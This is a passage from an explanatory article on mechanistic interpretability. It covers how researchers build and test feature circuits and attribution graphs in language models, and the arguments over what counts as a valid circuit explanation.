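For example, suppose a feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from an error node. The output gets 80% of its input from this feature and 20% directly from the token. The token's influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the error node's is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Because the calculation uses absolute values, an inhibiting feature counts as much as a promoting one.

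The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, and the graph's completeness score was 0.70. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes. With 236 nodes, the score was 0.87.

Researchers have to group features because the features are often narrower than the concepts they care about. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

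The finished graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activations and check whether later features and the output change as predicted.

### From Dallas to Austin in two steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

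The graph has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both branches then activate features that promote "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model takes two steps on this prompt, although a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

They tested the branches by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model:

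| Inhibited group | Groups that became weaker | Group that stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, say "Austin" | say a capital |
| capital | say a capital, say "Austin" | Texas |

Inhibiting the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while inhibiting the features that promote a capital led to completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activations.

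The swap is better evidence than inhibition alone, because damaging a model can change its answer for many reasons but would rarely produce the correct capital of another state. The swap also indicates that the later features respond to whichever state the intermediate features represent, rather than promoting "Austin" whenever the prompt mentions Dallas. Still, the researchers chose the feature groups and the strengths of the interventions. Changes in the output matter most, because the interventions guarantee some of the changes in intermediate features, and those changes don't test the graph.

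### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" in *Circuit Tracing* comes closer to a full feature circuit because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For these inputs, they know the function each feature computes as well as its connections.

Claude 3.5 Haiku works on the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. One path takes the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the answer ends in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate the sum at about 92. Together they give 95.

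When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the estimate of the answer's size hardly changed. The model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the features for 9 led to the answer 91, not the 92 that would fit with adding 6 to itself.

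Between the input digits and the sum, the model has features for specific combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These are necessary because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. Its pre-activation P adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, so

P(1, 4) + P(2, 3) = P(1, 3) + P(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, and the feature would wrongly fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The computation therefore has to take more than one step, using the intermediate features to avoid this error.

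The example also shows how easily labels can be wrong. Looking only at ordinary text, the researchers had thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected "6 plus 9". They could correct the label because they had the complete list of sums, but no such list exists for features such as those involved in refusing a request.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the computation. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

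The substitute model also failed to predict the 18-layer model's most likely next token on half of the harder test prompts. The graphs give correct outputs only because they include error nodes.

A fairer test is whether both models respond to a change in the same way, which *Circuit Tracing* calls mechanistic faithfulness. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so we can trust a single edge more than a prediction about a long chain.

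The graphs show only active features, so they can also miss the reason for an answer when it depends on other features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work if we already suspect what is missing, but searching through millions of inactive features remains difficult.

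### Models trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided substitute layers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

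They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
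2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This explains what the head copies and why it attends to the opening mark. The main components of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

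On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error. They were also necessary for the tasks, since removing them severely reduced performance. Gao and colleagues say that sparse feature circuits, by contrast, need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

In a second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets. The researchers realized that long lists should cause errors, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, which is more convincing evidence for the circuit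 than reproducing known answers. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too. The researchers could also make the sparse model predict two brackets for a flat list by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before it.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. They consider the method unsuitable for the most capable models.

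They have therefore begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. The approach worked less well on a second task, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

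*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, because small circuits for chosen tasks don't show that the rest of a sparse model is equally clear. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. This finding doesn't settle whether the extracted circuits are accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that setting the nodes outside a circuit to their averages is an imperfect test, and Drori's later results suggest that the circuits can be misleading.

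### Unexplained error

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so we can't trace a path back through them. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which a user scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malicious software. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

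Larger transcoders reduce the error, with diminishing returns, and the transcoder's design also affects it. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.61, while ordinary transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37.

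An error node might contain features that the transcoder hasn't learned, or something that isn't made of features at all, and the graph can't show which. So the graph is evidence that the model computes some features from earlier ones, but not that its whole computation works this way. Weight-sparse models have no error nodes because their circuits consist of the model's own weights, but they differ from ordinary language models.

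### How the model chooses where to attend

Attribution graphs hold the attention scores fixed, so they leave out how the model computed those scores. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". A well-known type of attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and attends to the word after it, so the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the head attended to it.

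In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph similarly showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that mark correct answers and confirmed their importance with interventions, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

Attention scores can be broken down into features as well. A score is the dot product of W_Q times the current token's vector and W_K times an earlier token's vector. If the first vector is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions dᵢ, and the second a sum with activations bⱼ and directions dⱼ, the score is

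Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ),

leaving aside errors and constants. Each term belongs to a pair of features. For "Sally", an important pair would be "this token is Aunt" and "the token before this one is Aunt". With 100 active features at each token, every head has 10,000 such pairs for every two tokens.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of explanation to attribution graphs. Gao and colleagues consider it progress, but note that the computation is often spread over many heads, so the resulting circuits are rarely simple. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable components in each head's attention scores. A team at Fudan University has trained substitutes for attention layers as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia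 users can now generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, according to the website's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

These repairs keep features as the basic units, but they require a broader definition of a circuit than the one for MLPs. In an MLP, a feature always depends on the same few earlier features, whereas with attention, the tokens it reads from depend on the prompt. A head also divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so a higher score for one token reduces the attention to all the others. A feature can therefore depend on tokens that contribute almost nothing to it directly.

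### Features spread over several layers

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs, which can hide steps. In the Copenhagen example from the section on substitute layers, ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen activating features for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthening each other from layer to layer. In the cross-layer graph, the Copenhagen features all appear in the first layer, and the graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening.

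Ordinary transcoders keep the order of the layers, but a single missing feature can break a chain. Neither kind of graph is clearly right. A graph with one early Copenhagen feature gives the wrong sequence of steps if the model builds that feature up gradually, but listing the feature seven times adds little if the later layers only amplify it. Researchers can change a feature over different ranges of layers to see where it matters, but *Circuit Tracing* often reports the range with the largest effect, so its results are a weak test of the order.

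A model's layers therefore don't necessarily correspond to the steps of its computation. The quotation-mark circuit has the opposite pattern, because its attention head reads features that the first MLP computed many layers earlier.

### Features that form curves

A language model can represent some quantities as positions on a curve, rather than along a single direction that grows with their value. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens and not characters. It represents this count on a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Each learned feature covers a section of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to particular locations.

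The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find the position on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which is one of several geometric steps towards the prediction. A simpler example shows why such a step is hard to describe with separate features. Suppose counts from 0 to 35 lie on a circle, 10 degrees apart. Rotating the circle by 50 degrees adds 5 to every count, with counts above 35 starting again from 0. A feature circuit with one feature per count would need 36 connections, from 0 to 5, from 1 to 6 and so on. These connections would all be correct, but the list would not show that they come from a single rotation.

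*Circuit Tracing* also says that its transcoder features for addition may not be the simplest way to divide up the model's method. It compares them with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number both by its size and by periodic patterns, like positions on a clock. Keeping only these two kinds of information preserved much of a model's ability to add. The transcoder features seem to describe the same method in smaller pieces.

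Curved representations conflict with the assumption that each feature has one direction, which sparse autoencoders and transcoders both rely on. They still fit the idea that a model computes new quantities from earlier ones, since the character count is a meaningful quantity that the model computes from token lengths. For such quantities, the curve may be a better node than the dozens of features that cover it, and the function on the edge would be a geometric operation instead of a list of weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has begun to look for the same kind of representation in open-weight models, and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

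## What must a feature circuit contain to count as an explanation?

A feature circuit explains a network if it describes how the network reaches its answers. Listing connected features or reproducing the answers isn't enough. Adler and colleagues name three things that per-prompt circuits leave out: the dependencies between features across all inputs, the function that computes each feature, and how the network carries out that function. A circuit can contain all three and still describe a computation that the network doesn't perform. Researchers therefore change the network's activations and check whether the output responds as the circuit predicts, but some wrong circuits pass these tests.

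### Explaining one output

Adler and colleagues regard the circuits that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders and transcoders as targeted approximations of a model, useful for debugging and teaching. They object to the three missing parts and also to the added components, which may omit important features that are hard to interpret.

For many purposes, though, a circuit for one input is enough. Someone who wants to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" doesn't need a list of the millions of inactive features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) describes a pragmatic view in which an explanation has to serve a stated goal, such as predicting or controlling a model, but needn't be the only correct one. The Dallas graph did well by this standard, since swapping its Texas features for California ones changed the model's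 answer to "Sacramento".

Explaining a single output involves a claim about other inputs. Suppose a network computes y = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), with an intermediate feature a for x₁ AND x₂. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the per-prompt circuit runs from x₁ and x₂ through a to y. Saying that y is true because both x₁ and x₂ are on implies that y would be false if either were off. This is correct here, but if a were x₁ OR x₂, the claim would be wrong and the graph would look the same. A per-prompt circuit can therefore explain an output only with evidence about similar inputs or about what happens when features change.

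### The three parts in a trained network

The 16-input network from the section on small networks learned an OR of eight ANDs. Its first dependency matrix has two marks in each of eight rows, and its second has eight marks in a single row. We can tell from these matrices that x₄ has no part in the feature for x₃ and x₁₁, but not whether the formula is true when only x₃ is on.

Adding the functions, "ANDs, then an OR", gives the correct answer for all 65,536 possible inputs. Each of the eight pairs is incomplete in three of its four combinations, so the formula is false for 3⁸ = 6,561 inputs and true for the other 58,975.

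The mechanism consists of the codes, the biases and the way the output neuron combines the hidden ones. The description "ANDs, then an OR" leaves out neuron 3, the negative witness that offsets the misleading signal when only x₃ and x₄ are on. Someone who knew only this abstract circuit couldn't say what damaging neuron 3 would do, or why an input with x₃ and x₄ on is one of the first places to look for errors.

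A smaller network shows how large this gap can be. The first section computed the four-variable formula with two neurons, one for each AND. The following five neurons can compute it too:

- p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)
- q₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- q₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and q₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The output step computes p − q₁ − q₂ − q₃ − q₄ and returns "true" if the result exceeds one half. The positive witness p fires when at least two inputs are on. The negative witnesses are q₁ to q₄, and one of them fires for each pair with exactly one input on.

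| Input | p | Pairs with one input on | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | false |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | false |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | true |

This network computes neither AND, even though "two ANDs, then an OR" correctly predicts its answers on all sixteen inputs. Its five activations are the same on 1, 1, 0, 0 as on 0, 0, 1, 1, so its output cannot depend on which pair is complete. An accurate circuit would contain a count of the active inputs and a count of the split pairs. The trained 16-input network is somewhere between these two designs, with a separate code for each AND but also negative witnesses that correct for the overlaps.

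### Tests that remove parts of a network

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests for a circuit they had found in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit identifies the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the next word after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be "Juana".

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should perform the task about as well as the whole model.
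- Completeness: removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both about equally.
- Minimality: every component of the circuit should matter, at least once some of the others are gone.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful circuit can leave out backup neurons. Suppose we add a spare copy of h₁, the neuron for x₁ AND x₂, to the two-neuron network. The circuit made up of h₁ and h₂ is faithful because it gives the correct output for all sixteen inputs. But it isn't complete, because if we remove h₁ from both the circuit and the whole network, the circuit outputs "false" on 1, 1, 0, 0, while the network still outputs "true" using the copy. If we include the copy in the circuit, removing h₁ alone changes nothing, but removing h₁ after the copy changes the output, so h₁ and the copy both pass the minimality test. Wang and colleagues found backup attention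 heads of this kind in GPT-2 small.

The scores also depend on how we remove the neurons outside the circuit. Suppose someone proposes that p alone is the circuit of the five-neuron network. If we set the negative witnesses to zero, p gives 12 of the 16 answers correctly and wrongly classifies four inputs, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, as true. If we instead set each negative witness to its average of 0.25, p gives 14 correct answers and wrongly classifies 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 as false. Either score might look respectable for a language model, yet the circuit omits four of the five neurons, and the two removal methods produce different errors.

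### Tests that swap activations between inputs

Researchers can give a component its activation from a different input instead of removing it. If h₁ signals only whether x₁ and x₂ are both on, its activations on any two inputs that match in this respect should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, makes many such replacements at random and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

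This test can find errors in the description of a single neuron. Suppose we claim that p in the five-neuron network signals "at least one pair is complete". Both 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 contain a complete pair, so p's activations on them should be interchangeable. But if we run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0 and give p its value from 1, 1, 0, 0, the total drops from 1 to 0 and the answer changes to "false", because p's value carries a count that the description left out.

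Causal abstraction compares a network with a complete algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds on definitions by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In practice, researchers take the new value from a run on one input, called the source, and insert it into a run on another, called the base.

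Take 1, 0, 1, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0, 0 as the source, and test the feature a = x₁ AND x₂:

1. On the base, the circuit has a = 0 and b = 0, so y is false.
2. On the source, a = 1. Putting this value into the base run gives y = 1 OR 0, which is true.
3. In the two-neuron network, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 on the base, and h₁ is 1 on the source. Putting this value into the base run gives a total of 1, so the network also answers "true".

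The two agree on this pair and on the other 255 combinations of base and source because h₁ always equals a. The share of combinations on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and here it is 100%.

The five-neuron network fails the test, whichever of its neurons we choose to represent a. When the base input is 1, 0, 1, 0, copying a from 1, 1, 0, 0 should make the answer true, and copying it from 0, 0, 1, 1 should leave it false. But both sources produce identical hidden activations, so copying from either must have the same result. The test can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same answers on every input.

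For a feature circuit, it also matters where the network represents each feature. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily determine this location. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable. Overlapping codes don't fit this scheme. In the 16-input network, the codes for x₃ AND x₁₁ and for x₉ AND x₁₃ share neurons 0 and 6, so copying the whole code of one AND overwrites part of the other.

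Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search deals with this by training a mapping, usually a rotation, that rewrites the layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into neuron activations. The mapping lets them find features spread over many neurons, but it is another trained component, and the test result depends on which kinds of mapping are allowed.

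### Features that are present but unused

A feature can be readable from a layer even if the network never uses it. Suppose a layer contains the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the inputs are 0 or 1. The second neuron computes "x₁ but not x₂". Subtracting it from the first gives x₁ AND x₂, although no neuron computes this AND and the next layer may never take the difference.

Wide layers contain very many such combinations. This helps explain why, in Hänni and colleagues' proof, one can read every pairwise AND from even a random layer if it is wide enough and few inputs are active.

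Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from being present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Successfully reading out a feature supports a claim near the bottom, but supporting one near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the behaviour changes. Likewise, they note that the network may not use a feature even if people can label it well.

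### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interventions can also mislead if the mapping is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task counts as a description of any network that solves the task. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
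- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In rough outline, the activations then identify the input exactly. After a swap, the new coordinates contain information about both the base and the source. The mapping can be built to convert each such combination back into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The mapping then computes that answer, and the network only has to output it.

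The five-neuron network violates the second assumption because the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 produce the same activations. This is why even an unlimited mapping of its hidden layer can't make it pass the test for a. Sutter and colleagues argue that such collisions are rare in practice, and prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly have none if we ignore rounding.

The problem appeared in experiments with mappings that researchers could train. The experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but a nonlinear mapping aligned the same simple algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer mapping reached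 nearly perfect accuracy throughout training and before training began.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. These came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training followed the model's own performance much more closely. The restriction assumes that networks encode features linearly, which the curved representations in the previous section give reason to doubt. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more plausible but couldn't give a formal reason to prefer them. The linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

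Another reply is to test whether the mapping generalizes. The nonlinear mapping failed on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences. The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers could learn one from limited data that also works on new inputs. But testing generalization with the same set of names didn't expose the problem, so the choice of test inputs matters.

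### When a linear mapping uses an unused feature

Some of the same researchers later found that linear mappings can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything, but a linear mapping can make gender appear to control the verb.

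To see how, let g be the value of the new neuron and s the model's number signal, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" gives g = −1 and s = −1, while "The woman" gives g = 1 and s = −1. Suppose the mapping has the coordinates g + s and g. The sum is −2 for "The man" and 0 for "The woman". If we put the woman's sum into the man's sentence and leave g at −1, s has to be 1, so the model writes a plural verb. Only the arithmetic of the mapping connects gender to the verb's number here, although it looks as if copying gender changed the number.

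The researchers call this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. They prove that suitable linear mappings exist if the separation is clean enough, and that suitable rotations exist under stricter conditions.

They then looked for such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a mapping that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, which shouldn't happen in a competent model of English. They acknowledge that this case is harmless because nobody would propose such a feature. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a benchmark had suggested that the model might represent whether to carry a one. Rotations couldn't align the model with this variable, but adding a linear step on just two coordinates made the alignment succeed.

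Two further checks suggested that the model doesn't use what the mapping found. First, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. The inputs separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement in number, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their verb forms. Second, the researchers removed both coordinates from the model, and its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. They caution that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't need the feature.

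Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues had earlier raised a similar example, and Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it uses directions that have no effect on their own, and that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. This is a good reply if the goal is control. But if a feature circuit is supposed to describe what the network computes when nobody intervenes, the carry feature fails, however well it controls the answer.

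### Many circuits for one network

Even when a test excludes many wrong circuits, it may leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They tested every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron.

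One neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate because its activations aren't just 0 or 1. For two inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 0, 1 or 2. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron computes OR, and if 1 also counts as "off", it computes AND. The way the next layer uses the neuron may rule out one of these interpretations. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes XOR, and its output is different when the first neuron's activation is 0 than when it is 1, so that neuron can't be an AND. More interpretations remain possible when the network has redundant neurons.

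Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for them. They found 159 places where one or the other had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. When they trained networks with hidden layers of different widths, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be several valid mappings between one network and one algorithm.

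These counts overstate the number of truly different explanations. A subnetwork can contain a smaller one that also gives the right answers, and a minimality test would exclude some of the larger ones. A subnetwork that works alone also need not be the part the whole network relies on, so the completeness test could exclude others. The researchers doubt that simplicity alone can select the right circuit, since one extra node is little reason to reject a different explanation.

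Training networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. The problem might therefore be less severe in larger models, which have to use their neurons for many purposes. However, a larger image classifier still had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

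One proposal is to require that an explanation account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving components out. Another is to accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. For feature circuits, accepting several seems reasonable when two circuits group the same steps differently, but not when they predict different results for the same change to the network.

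### Substitutes that work differently

A substitute layer can pass every comparison of outputs and still use a different mechanism. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this "mechanistic unfaithfulness" in a toy model in 2025. A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose an original layer computes

½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which for positive inputs is the smaller of the two. If the training data contains only zeros and ones, a substitute with the single feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) reproduces every output exactly. It also uses fewer features, so a sparsity penalty would favour it over a copy of the original. With x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, however, the original gives 0.5 and the substitute gives 0.

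The substitute's circuit, a single AND, correctly summarizes the layer's outputs on the training data. It is wrong as a description of the layer's neurons and as a prediction of what the layer does outside that data. Comparing both layers under interventions can detect the difference if the interventions include values such as 0.5. This is why researchers test attribution graphs by changing features in the original model.

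### Proofs instead of samples

All these tests use a selection of inputs and interventions, whereas a proof covers every case. Gross and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a proof's length can measure understanding. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but a shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

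We could prove that the five-neuron network computes the formula by checking all sixteen inputs or by using its two counts, the number c of complete pairs and the number m of split pairs.

1. The number of active inputs is 2c + m, because a complete pair contributes two and a split pair one.
2. If c is at least 1, then p = 2c + m − 1. The negative witnesses subtract m, so the total is 2c − 1, which is at least 1, and the answer is "true".
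3. If c is 0, then p is never greater than m, so the total is at most 0 and the answer is "false".

The same proof works for a network of this design with eight pairs, where checking every input would take 65,536 runs. The proof relies on having the right mechanism. Someone who believed that the network computes two ANDs would look for a neuron that signals each AND and find none, so their proof would fail at its first step.

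Trained networks are less tidy, and a proof about them usually gives a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues applied the idea to small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that small errors with no clear structure add up, making it hard to write a proof that is both short and tight. Most language model behaviours also have no exact specification to prove. Even where a proof about accuracy is possible, it doesn't establish the mechanism. Knowing the true mechanism makes such a proof easier to find, but a short proof that mentions no features would be equally valid.

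Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn the circuit first, so they don't have to search for one. Their algorithm picks a few inputs that strongly affect the remaining errors, fits a small formula to them, and combines it with the previous formulas by XOR. It then translates the AND, OR and XOR gates into small ReLU subnetworks, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove correct. The certificate covers these subnetworks and how they fit together, so individual neurons need not have a meaning.

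The resulting networks were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones in some settings, including several with little data, and less accurate in others. The accuracy guarantee applies only when what remains to be learned at each stage depends on a few inputs, at most four out of 16. The formula with eight ANDs depends on all 16, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method gives a complete feature circuit for the networks it builds, but it can't explain a network already trained by gradient descent.

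### A list of requirements

| Requirement | Disputed? |
|---|---|
| State the features, their dependencies and the inputs for which these hold | Only in scope: Adler and colleagues want all inputs, while a per-prompt circuit covers one |
| Give the function that computes each feature | Yes, for explanations of single outputs |
| Describe the mechanism, including neurons that only correct errors | Yes: the pragmatic view requires it only if it helps with prediction or control |
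| Predict the effects of removing and swapping activations, including on new inputs | Hardly as a requirement, but passing is not sufficient |
| Limit how flexibly a mapping may search for features | Yes: linear mappings may miss curved features and can still find parasite features |
| Show that the network needs each feature in normal operation | Partly: removal is the usual test, but backups can hide a feature's importance |
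| Exclude rival circuits | Yes: some researchers accept several explanations if each serves its purpose |
| Prove that the circuit accounts for the network's behaviour | Yes: so far, this is practical only for small or specially built networks |
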